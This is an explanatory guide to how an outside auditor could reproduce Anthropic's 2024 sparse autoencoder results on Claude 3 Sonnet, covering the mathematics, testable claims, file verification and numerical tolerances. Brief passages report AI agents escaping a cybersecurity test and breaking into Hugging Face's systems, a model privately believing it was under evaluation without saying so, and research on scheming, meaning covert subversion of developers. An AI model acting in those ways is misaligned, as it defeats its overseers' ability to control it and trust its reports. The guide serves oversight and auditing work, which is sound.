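# How an auditor could reproduce a developer's sparse dictionary results

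## What a sparse dictionary result claims, and who could check it

A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions that researchers learn from an AI model's internal activity. A small number of these directions is enough to rebuild that activity at any one moment. Developers train these dictionaries to find out what their models represent while processing text. They report that many of the directions match concepts a person would recognise, such as a famous bridge or an error in code, and that turning a direction up or down changes what the model writes. Anyone with enough computing power can test these claims on a model whose weights (the numbers that training sets) are public. If the model is proprietary, only the developer and people it gives access to can test them. Here, an auditor is an outsider with that access who repeats the developer's work to check it.

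The running example is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The paper reported that dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product, contained millions of directions, many of them interpretable and some related to deception, bias and dangerous content. Anthropic published the work on its own site in May 2024 and posted it to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026.

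### What developers decompose, and why

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Most layers have two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. Each block adds its result to the vector, and this running total is the residual stream. An activation is one such vector at a particular layer and token. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

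Researchers have tried to interpret the MLP's activation vector one number at a time, where each number is the activation of a single unit, or neuron, but this often fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, or direction in the space of activations. This works as long as few concepts occur at the same time, because then they seldom interfere.

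If that is right, the meaningful units are directions, and there are more of them than the vector has numbers. Recovering a long list of concept strengths from a shorter list of numbers is impossible in general but becomes feasible when nearly all the strengths are zero, which is why the dictionary has to be sparse.

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons. They stayed agnostic on whether models consist of such parts or whether the parts are a convenient description after the fact. They worried that a very powerful method might find patterns in the activations that the model itself cannot use. This was part of why they chose the sparse autoencoder, which is about as powerful as the model's own MLP layers. Even so, a direction that a dictionary finds may not affect what the model does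 next, and checking whether it does requires a separate test.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder, which turns an activation into a few non-zero numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers back into an approximate activation. Templeton and colleagues call each unit in between a "feature", but an auditor does better with separate words for the unit and the developer's claim about it. Here, "latent" means the numbered unit alone, and "feature" means a latent together with the concept that the developer says it stands for.

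Write **x** for an activation with *D* numbers and *F* for the number of latents. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the encoder computes the strength of latent *i* as

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot}\cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The decoder holds one direction **d**ᵢ for each latent and a constant vector **c**. It multiplies each direction by the strength of its latent and adds everything up:

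$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{c}$$

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2\right]$$

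The left-hand term penalizes poor reconstruction. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, penalizes every latent that fires in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty includes the length of each decoder direction because training could otherwise shrink every strength and lengthen every direction to match, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

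A toy case with two-number activations and three latents shows the trade-off. The decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length one, with no constant vector, and λ is 0.4. The encoder weights are (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with biases 0, −2 and −0.2. The activation is (3, 4).

- Latent 1 gets 3 − 4 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0.
- Latent 2 gets −3 + 4 − 2 = −1, which also becomes 0.
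- Latent 3 gets 1.8 + 3.2 − 0.2 = 4.8, and it fires.

The reconstruction is 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84). The squared error is 0.04, the penalty is 0.4 × 4.8 = 1.92, and the loss is 1.96. Latents 1 and 2 at strengths 3 and 4 would have rebuilt the activation perfectly, but the penalty, and therefore the loss, would have been 0.4 × 7 = 2.8. So the loss is lower with one latent and a small error than with two latents and no error. It is also lower at a strength of 4.8 than at the exact 5, because the last 0.2 adds more to the penalty than it removes from the error. L1 penalties generally have this side effect of pulling strengths below their accurate values.

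Small differences in set-up change the numbers. Templeton and colleagues first rescale all activations so that their average squared length equals *D*, and their λ of 5 is meaningful only on that scale. The 2023 encoder first subtracts the decoder's constant vector from the activation, a step the 2024 formula omits. An auditor who loads the 2024 weights into the 2023 formula will get wrong feature strengths and no error message.

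Other dictionaries change part of this design. A TopK autoencoder keeps the *k* strongest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero, and leaves values above it unchanged. A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input, so its latents approximate the block's computation. A crosscoder uses one shared set of latents to reconstruct activations from several layers or several models.

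### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues studied the fine-tuned version 3.0 of Claude 3 Sonnet that customers used. They took activations from the residual stream because it is smaller than the MLP layer and so takes less compute to work on, and they took them halfway through the model because they expected to find abstract concepts there. To choose the length of the largest training run, they trained dictionaries of different sizes for different durations and fitted a scaling law to how the loss fell with more compute.

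They reported the share of dead latents in each of the three dictionaries, counting a latent as dead if it never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Dictionary | Latents | Dead | Latents still alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

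The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. Whether a latent counts as dead also depends on the sample. With fewer than 300 latents active on each token, 10 million tokens produce fewer than 3 billion firings, or an average of under 90 per latent in the 34M dictionary. A latent for a very rare concept could therefore work properly and still be counted as dead.

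The two other headline scores are loose bounds. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so the latents may fail to capture up to 35% of it. An auditor could confirm the second bound by measuring either 66% or 85%, and readers still would not learn which dictionary did better.

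Anthropic withheld some details, citing safety and competition. The paper doesn't give the model's size, some plots have no units, and the text examples use a simplified tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). An outside reader can therefore see the shape of some results but can't quantify them.

### Four kinds of claim

The paper's assertions are of four kinds, and evidence for one kind does little for the others.

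*Claims about scores*, such as 65% of variance explained, 300 active latents or 2% dead latents, are the plainest, and an auditor can recompute them. It is less clear what they imply about the dictionary's quality. Templeton and colleagues treat the training loss as a useful proxy for quality but say that they lack a gold standard. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a single number that would show whether an autoencoder was working, and found none that satisfied them.

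*Claims about latents in general* are claims that a latent picked at random will usually have a meaning a person can state. Supporting them requires random samples. The paper provides some, and also compares latents with neurons, using a language model as the judge.

A sparse dictionary result can also include *claims about named features*. The paper says that latent 31164353 of the 34M dictionary stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, and that three others stand for brain sciences, monuments and tourist attractions, and transit infrastructure. To support the labels, the researchers had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, rate passages on which each latent fired, from 0 for an irrelevant label to 3 for a label that cleanly fits the highlighted text. They picked these four because their meanings were simple, and they say that the four do not represent the rest. The ratings are evidence about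 specificity, which is how often the labelled concept is present when the latent fires. The researchers set out to establish specificity and an effect on behaviour for each feature, but not sensitivity, which is how often the latent fires when the concept is present. Sensitivity matters a good deal to anyone who wants to use a latent as an alarm, because a latent with high specificity can still miss most instances of the concept.

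*Causal claims* hold that changing a latent changes the model's behaviour in the way its label predicts. A match between a latent's label and its effect is useful evidence because, as Bricken and colleagues point out, SAE training does not use the latents' effects on the model's output, so training did not build the match in. The safety interest of sparse dictionaries depends on claims of this kind. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things, and they acknowledge in their abstract that "we lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations".

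### Three kinds of check

An auditor can repeat a result in three ways, which differ in how much of the developer's work they take on trust.

The easiest check is re-execution, which means running the developer's own code on the stored dictionary and data. If this reproduces the published numbers, they came from that code, and nobody mistyped them or mixed up two versions of the model. But re-execution also repeats any mistake in the code. If a script measured explained variance on the same text that trained the dictionary, for example, re-execution would produce the same inflated figure.

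Recomputing, in which the auditor keeps the model and the dictionary but writes new code and uses new text, would expose that error. It takes more labour than machine time, and a disagreement is ambiguous at first because the fault may lie in the auditor's version, such as a forgotten rescaling. Once both sides have traced the difference, the result is evidence about the dictionary and not only about a script. Most tests of named features and causal claims call for recomputing because the auditor has reason to doubt the developer's choice of examples.

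When training anew, the auditor also does without the developer's dictionary. The auditor trains new dictionaries on the same model and checks whether they score alike and contain similar latents, since runs that differ only in their random starting point can disagree. This takes a lot of compute. According to Templeton and colleagues, training compute grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so a step of the 34M dictionary takes about 32 times as much compute as a step of the 1M one. An auditor would start with the 1M dictionary and might not train the larger one.

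All three require the auditor to load the model's weights, or at least to record activations in bulk and write altered ones back while the model runs. A chat window or a paid API doesn't give enough access.

### Who has access in late 2026

Until recently, hardly any outsiders worked inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator of advanced AI models, had begun working with "employee-like access". It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that METR's six people have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. The same article cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, who says that expertise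 and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Employee-like access could well include weights and activations, but the phrase alone doesn't establish that, because many of a company's employees never work with either.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up the company's own research, describes what happened to its findings before release. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information that could help other developers. METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. A developer would probably treat a dictionary audit the same way, since competitors want details such as model size, training data and training recipes. The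 public might then learn that an auditor had reproduced a score, but not what the score was.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations that are to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire is an interpretability company, so at least one of the four has the skills for a dictionary audit. A single assignment can be narrow, however. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to review the company's tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

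Investigators can also work on site without examining a model's internals. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" never appear in METR's 91-page report. The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. An auditor would want written confirmation that the model in question can still be run.

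No outsider appears to have published a rerun of dictionary results on a proprietary model's weights. The closest published work replicates methods. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* takes Anthropic's published technique for tracing a computation through a model and applies it to a mechanism that researchers already understood. Such work can show that a technique does what its inventors say, but not that latent 31164353 of a dictionary held by Anthropic fires on the Golden Gate Bridge.

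### Where dictionaries stand

Developers have become less enthusiastic since 2024. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its main programme had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but it now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Part of the reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. This makes inspecting activations more urgent, even as developers grow less hopeful of a complete decomposition.

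Researchers now use other tools alongside dictionaries. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used this method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Researchers are also still working on SAEs. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026, members of the company's fellows programme call them "a valuable tool" and propose a variant that averages over a whole turn of conversation. This newer work does not affect whether the 2024 claims are true, and nobody independent has checked them.

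A more basic challenge comes from Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay that he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that a network's own neurons are interpretable after all. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports the measurements, made on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. That is an easy contrast, since most random text has nothing to do with any given neuron, and the work is a company's own, on one model. The results still matter for an audit because Templeton and colleagues argue for their latents partly by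 comparing them with neurons. An auditor who repeats that comparison should describe the neurons with the best methods of 2026, since almost any dictionary will look good against poorly described neurons.

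## Turning the publication into testable claims and securing the materials

Most sentences in a research paper are too imprecise to test as written. Templeton and colleagues state that their dictionaries explain at least 65% of the variance, but two careful people could write different code to test this and reach opposite conclusions. An auditor therefore starts by rewriting each published claim as a quantity to measure, a population of inputs or latents to measure it on, a tolerance, and a result that would count as failure. The auditor also has to obtain the files behind the published results and confirm that they are the right ones.

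There is a recent precedent for organising an audit around claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from late September, proposes that outside evaluators working inside a company should set out to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. Apollo's subject is scheming, in which an AI model covertly subverts its developer in pursuit of goals nobody intended. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make:

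- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
- The model never attempted it while the company used the model internally.
- The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

Some of these claims are much easier to refute than others. One confirmed attempt would refute the claim about internal use, but almost no evidence could refute the claim about strong evaluations until somebody defines "strong". OpenAI also considers evaluation reports most useful when they specify which claim the set-up was designed to test. Claims about dictionaries are easier to make precise than claims about scheming because many already contain a number.

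### Five claims, rewritten

The table restates five claims about the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries in testable form. The tolerances and thresholds are illustrative, and an auditor would agree on the real ones with the developer. Clamping a latent means holding it at a fixed value while the model runs. A matched control is the same intervention on a random or unrelated direction of equal size.

| Published claim | Quantity | Population | Tolerance | Failure |
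|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reconstruction explains at least 65% of the variance | 1 minus squared error divided by variance | 10 million tokens of new text, similar to the dictionary's training text | 1 point | Below 64% |
| About 2% of latents in the 1M dictionary are dead | Share of latents that never fire | All 1,048,576 latents, on 10 million tokens | 1 point | Below 1% or above 3% |
| For 82% of latents in the 1M dictionary, the best-matching neuron has a correlation of 0.3 or less | Share of latents for which this holds, over neurons in all earlier layers | 1,000 live latents drawn at random | 4 points | Below 78% or above 86% |
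| The strongest activations of latent 31164353 are "essentially all" references to the Golden Gate Bridge | Share of passages that refer to the bridge, with "essentially all" read as 95% | 200 new passages on which the latent fires above half its recorded maximum | 3 points | Fewer than 184 of 200 |
| Clamping the code-error latent, 1013764 in the 1M dictionary, makes the model report an error in correct code | Share of outputs with an error message, minus the share under a matched control, with 50 points as the target | 200 correct snippets written by the auditor, latent clamped to three times its maximum | 10 points | Difference below 40 points |

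The first row looks simple but hides a choice of formula. Explained variance compares the dictionary's squared error with the spread of the activations around their mean **x̄**:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1-\frac{\sum \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2}$$

Some code measures the spread from zero instead. Suppose the mean vector accounts for 30% of the activations' average squared length, and the dictionary's average squared error is also 30% of that figure. Measured from zero, the dictionary explains 70%. Measured from the mean, the spread is 70% of the average squared length, so the dictionary explains 1 − 0.3/0.7, or 57%, and fails the test it passed when the spread was measured from zero.

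The population of text matters as much. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text similar to part of the model's pretraining data, with no conversations in the format customers use, and they list this as a limitation. A low score on chat transcripts would be useful to know about, but it wouldn't contradict the 65% figure.

In the claim about the Golden Gate Bridge latent, "greatest" and "essentially all" are vague. Templeton and colleagues say the latent also activates more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges, so the auditor has to decide where strong activations begin. Half the recorded maximum is one reasonable cut-off. The limit of 184 is based on sampling probabilities. If 95% of all strongly activating passages refer to the bridge, a sample of 200 will contain fewer than 184 such passages only about 2% of the time. If the true share is 85%, the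 sample will reach 184 less than 1% of the time. With 20 passages, the two cases would be hard to tell apart.

The steering claim needs the most interpretation, because the paper supports it with a single displayed example. The researchers gave the model a short Python session containing a correct function that adds two numbers, clamped the latent to three times its maximum, and the model produced a made-up error message. The narrow reading is that this happened once, which the auditor can test by running the same prompt. The broad reading is that the latent controls whether the model treats code as faulty, and testing that takes many new snippets and a control. The test in the table covers the broad reading, which is the one that matters for safety. The auditor chose the 50-point target, since the paper gives no rate. Before the test, the developer should either agree that the broad reading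 is fair or say that it claims only the narrow one.

### What to ask for

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators and developers agree on access rights, security rules and legal protections before an assessment starts. It also recommends that the developer grant any further request for information during the assessment unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the evaluator. These recommendations focus on how a company monitors, restricts and aligns the AI systems it uses internally. An auditor of dictionaries would do well to list each file in the agreement, because a general promise of access may not cover a set of weights from 2024.

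| Material | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model checkpoint (the exact saved weights) | A later version of the same model gives slightly different activations, and every score shifts |
| Dictionary weights | A retrained dictionary numbers its latents differently, so "31164353" no longer identifies anything |
| Layer and read-out point | "Halfway through the model" fits several places, and a neighbouring one gives plausible but wrong numbers |
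| Normalisation constant | Activations reach the encoder at the wrong length, and the wrong latents fire |
| Tokenizer | Text splits in different places, so activations can't be compared token by token |
| Chat template (the format that marks whose turn it is) | Steering prompts reach the model in a form it was not trained on |
| Activation-sampling code | The auditor can't tell which tokens counted, such as whether the developer skipped the start of each document |
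| Evaluation text, with an index of the training text | The auditor can't separate new text from text the dictionary was trained on |
| Latent descriptions | The auditor tests a guess at the label, and the developer can reply that it meant something else |
| Judge prompts and the judge model | The same passage may earn a 2 where the developer's judge gave it a 3 |
| Steering code and each latent's recorded maximum | The auditor steers at a different strength or on different tokens |
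| Log of unpublished experiments | A typical success looks the same as the best of fifty attempts |

Several of these failures are easy to miss. The toy dictionary from the previous section shows what happens if the auditor forgets to rescale the activations by the normalisation constant. On the activation (3, 4), its third latent fired at 4.8 and the other two stayed at zero. If the vector arrives three times too long, as (9, 12), the third latent fires at 14.8 and the second fires at 1 when it should be at zero. The error changes which latents are active as well as how strongly they fire, because the encoder's biases do not grow with the input. The auditor should also ask whether the developer has already folded the constant into the stored weights, because rescaling the activations would then apply it twice.

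Mismatched units can also cause errors. Templeton and colleagues define a latent's activation as the encoder's output multiplied by the length of that latent's decoder direction. An auditor who uses the encoder's output alone will get activations that differ from the published ones by a factor that varies from latent to latent. The paper states steering strengths as multiples of a latent's maximum activation, which depends on how much text the developer searched. If the auditor searches less text and finds a maximum only 80% as high, clamping the latent to three times that maximum will set it to only 2.4 times the developer's maximum.

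To repeat the specificity ratings, the auditor needs to know whether Claude 3 Opus is still available, because it rated about 1,000 activations for each of the four showcase features. All of those activations came from the dictionary's training data. The ratings may well hold on other text, but the auditor needs the index of training text to find out. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) gives the related advice that anyone deploying a dictionary should tie it to the exact model checkpoint and data distribution on which its features were validated.

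Developers will probably resist handing over the log of unpublished experiments more than anything else on the list, and it may be incomplete, but it is still worth pressing for. If steering an arbitrary latent gives a striking output 5% of the time, a researcher who tries 20 latents has a 64% chance of finding at least one striking example. The log also helps an auditor interpret reports of having found nothing. Templeton and colleagues report no evidence of features whose effects differ from what their activation patterns suggest. If they looked closely at 10 features picked at random, such mismatches could still affect about a quarter of all features. If they looked at 1,000, the figure would be about 0.3%.

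Some requests for materials will fail, and readers of the audit need to know which ones. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an arrangement that places six Apollo staff inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. An auditor with the same right could publish the table above with a column showing what the developer supplied.

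### Checking that these are the right files

A developer could accidentally hand over the wrong dictionary, especially after two years and several changes of storage. It could also, in principle, hand over a better one than the paper used. The auditor can guard against both by working in a fixed order.

1. On the first day, the auditor computes a hash of every file. A hash is a short fingerprint, 64 characters long in the common SHA-256 system, that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. It reveals nothing useful about the weights, so a developer that would never let the dictionary leave the building can let the hash leave.
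2. The auditor deposits the hashes with someone outside the company.
3. Only then does the auditor draw the random seed, the number that determines which latents, passages and control directions the tests will use. A public source that neither side controls, such as the next national lottery draw, would do. The auditor also writes the test prompts at this stage.
4. Before each run, the auditor hashes the files again and compares.

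The order matters because a developer that knew the sample in advance could supply a dictionary, or a set of latent descriptions, that did well on it. Once the hashes are on deposit, the auditor could detect any later substitution.

Hashes prove only that the files did not change during the audit. To connect the files with the 2024 paper, the auditor needs something that was public in 2024. The paper's web version shows each feature's top examples and links to a larger random sample of texts with the activation marked on each token. The auditor picks a few dozen of these texts at random, runs them through the model and dictionary, and compares the resulting activations with the published ones token by token. A substitute dictionary would almost certainly fail this test because training assigns latent numbers arbitrarily. Even if a new 34M dictionary had a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge,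 the chance that it would have the published number, 31164353, would be about one in 34 million.

The web version shows activation strength as depth of colour and uses a simplified tokenizer, so the auditor should ask for the raw numbers and token boundaries. Even if the activations match, part of the material remains unchecked. A latent's activation depends on the first half of the model, the encoder and the length of the latent's decoder direction, but not on which way that direction points or on the model's later layers. The paper's examples of unsteered output can help to identify the later layers, and a recomputed reconstruction score tests the decoder.

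### Why the numbers will not match exactly

Even with the right files, the auditor's numbers will usually differ from the developer's in the last few digits. Computers round after every operation, so the order of operations affects the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A large model adds up millions of numbers, in an order that depends on the chip, software version and batch size.

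Bal struggled to make every rerun produce identical files while auditing autoencoders trained on a tiny synthetic model, in work mainly about whether latents that match a concept also affect the output. The files differed at first because they recorded how long each run had taken, and then because the optimiser (the routine that adjusts weights in training) added numbers in a varying order. After Bal fixed both problems, the files still differed between Windows and Linux, because the two builds of the same version of the software library PyTorch are different compiled programs that round differently. Bal concluded that byte-exact reproduction across platforms is "unavailable by construction", and now promises identical files only within one fixed software environment. On other machines, Bal promises agreement to within one part in 10,000, and allows counts that depend on a borderline case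 to differ by one. For example, the number of features that a poorly trained dictionary had recovered was 18 on Linux and 19 on Windows, although every continuous measurement agreed to four decimal places.

An auditor of a commercial model shouldn't copy Bal's one part in 10,000. Large models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which a single rounding can change a value by up to 0.4%. It is better to measure the noise. The auditor runs the same few thousand passages several times, on different machines and in different batch sizes, and sets the tolerance a little wider than the spread. For single activations, a rule with two parts works well:

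$$|a_{\text{auditor}}-a_{\text{developer}}| \le t_{\text{abs}} + t_{\text{rel}}\,|a_{\text{developer}}|$$

With an absolute tolerance of 0.05 plus a relative tolerance of 1%, an auditor's value can differ from a developer's value of 8.20 by up to 0.132, so 8.26 passes. The absolute tolerance is needed for latents near zero, because a latent that is 0 on one machine and 0.03 on another would fail any purely relative test even though nothing is wrong. In generated text, one changed token can alter everything after it, so the auditor instead compares the model's next-token probabilities on a fixed text, or the rate of some behaviour over many outputs.

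A tolerance can also be too wide to detect errors. Bal tests for this by corrupting the results, changing a count by two or a measurement by 1%, and requiring the comparison to fail. A dictionary auditor can do the same by reading activations from a neighbouring layer, leaving out the normalisation, or loading a later checkpoint of the model. If the comparison still passes, the tolerance is too loose to show that the files are the right ones.

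### Fixing the thresholds before the first run

The auditor therefore has many defensible choices. Three definitions of a score, two bodies of text and two cut-offs already give twelve possible results, and someone who sees all twelve can find a reason to prefer the one they hoped for. Developers want their claims to hold up, and auditors may want a finding worth publishing or an invitation to come back. For the Golden Gate Bridge latent, specificity falls as activations weaken, so choosing the cut-off after seeing the ratings may determine the verdict.

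Before running any test, the auditor writes down the quantities, populations, tolerances and failure thresholds, and deposits a hash of that document with the hashes of the files. The auditor can measure noise and do trial runs earlier, but only on latents and passages that the real tests will exclude. If the plan turns out to be wrong, for instance because a latent fires too rarely to yield 200 passages, the auditor can change it but should date the change, give the reason, and also report the result under the original threshold if one exists.

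## Recomputing reconstruction, sparsity and downstream loss

Once the files are verified and the thresholds deposited, the auditor can start with the scores that need no judgement about meaning: how well the dictionary rebuilds activations, how many latents it uses, how many never fire, and how much worse the model predicts text when it uses the rebuilt activations. Templeton and colleagues report the first three. Their headline scores don't include the fourth, so measuring it adds new evidence about the dictionaries.

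### Running the test

1. The auditor draws about 10 million tokens of new text that resembles the dictionary's training text. Text written after May 2024, when the paper appeared, can't have been in the training data of the model or the dictionary.
2. The auditor runs the model on this text and records the activation at the read-out point for every token, together with the token's position in its document. This clean run also gives the model's normal loss.
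3. The auditor rescales each activation, encodes it, decodes it, and reverses the rescaling.
4. Before using any reconstruction, the auditor writes the recorded activations back into the model unchanged. The loss has to match the clean loss to within rounding. If it doesn't, the fault is in the code that reads and writes activations.
5. The auditor runs the model again with the reconstruction in place of the activation at every token, and the later layers continue from there. Researchers call this splicing.
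6. Two more runs replace every activation with zeros and with the average activation. They show how bad the loss gets when the layer carries no information about the text.

Step 4 takes one extra run and can save days of work. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, had to patch a standard test suite because a software library had changed how a model layer returns its output. That fault was easy to notice because it crashed the program, but a fault that writes the activation to the wrong place may still produce a believable loss.

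Running the dictionary can take more compute than running the model. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the length of Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, but suppose they have 8,192 numbers, like those of the open model Llama-3.1-70B. The encoder of the 34M dictionary then has about 275 billion weights, roughly four times as many as Llama-3.1-70B. Encoding 10 million tokens would take about four H100-hours at 40% of the chip's peak speed, and holding the weights would take the memory of at least seven H100s. The 1M dictionary needs a thirty-second of the compute and memory. Storage is less of a problem because the auditor can add up most scores batch by batch and discard the activations.

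### Scores for reconstruction and sparsity

The auditor computes explained variance with the formula from the previous section, which measures the spread of activations from their mean. For *N* tokens with activations **x**ₜ and a dictionary of *F* latents, the other two scores are:

$$\text{L0}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\#\{i: f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)>0\}$$

$$\text{dead share}=\frac{1}{F}\,\#\{i: f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)=0 \text{ for every } t\}$$

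Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report and correct an error in their own code for L0, the average number of latents that fire per token. The code counted firings over 106,496 activations but divided by 100,000. With that error, a TopK dictionary that keeps 64 latents per token appears to use 68, which is impossible. A ReLU dictionary doesn't limit how many latents can fire per token, so the same error could go unnoticed. An auditor would catch it with an independently written script that divides the total number of firings by the number of tokens.

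Some newer designs make it less clear what to count. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the encoder produces about 20 non-zero values per token, but the decoder reads more than 20 because its input is a running state that also contains values left over from earlier tokens. For such a dictionary, the auditor should count the non-zero values the decoder reads. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, the two counts are the same.

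The dead share depends heavily on sample size. If a latent fires on a fraction *r* of tokens, independently each time, the chance that it stays silent over *N* tokens is

$$(1-r)^N\approx e^{-rN}$$

A latent that fires on average once per ten million tokens has a 37% (*e*⁻¹) chance of never firing in a sample of ten million tokens, the size that Templeton and colleagues used. In a sample of 100 million, the chance falls to about 0.005%.

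Real firings aren't independent, which makes the problem worse. A latent for an obscure village may fire ten times in one article and then not again for a long time. If it still averages one firing per ten million tokens, such an article appears only once per 100 million tokens, and the chance that the latent never fires in a sample of ten million rises to about 90%.

To check the published shares of 2%, 35% and 65%, the auditor has to use a sample of the same size, ten million tokens, because a larger one would give lower figures. The auditor then runs the silent latents on ten times as much text to find out how many are really dead. Sample sizes vary widely between papers. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) judges dead latents on 5,000 held-out tokens, so a latent that fires once per 5,000 tokens on average has a 37% chance of being counted as dead. The same latent would fire about 2,000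 times in Anthropic's sample.

### What the damage to predictions means

A language model's loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Loss recovered places the spliced loss on a scale between the clean loss and the loss after ablation:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{clean}}}$$

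Suppose the clean loss is 2.00 and the spliced loss is 2.20. Replacing the activations with zeros gives a loss of 12.0, and replacing them with their average gives 7.0.

| Baseline | Calculation | Loss recovered | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | (12.0 − 2.20) / (12.0 − 2.00) | 98% | 0.20 |
| Average activation | (7.0 − 2.20) / (7.0 − 2.00) | 96% | 0.20 |

The loss increases by 0.20 in both cases, and only the baseline differs. With zeros as the baseline, a dictionary that increased the loss by 0.40, twice as much, would also score 96%. An auditor should therefore always report the raw increase with its units, since 0.20 in natural logarithms (nats) is 0.29 in bits. An increase of 0.20 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by about 18% on a typical token, which is hard to see from a score of 98%.

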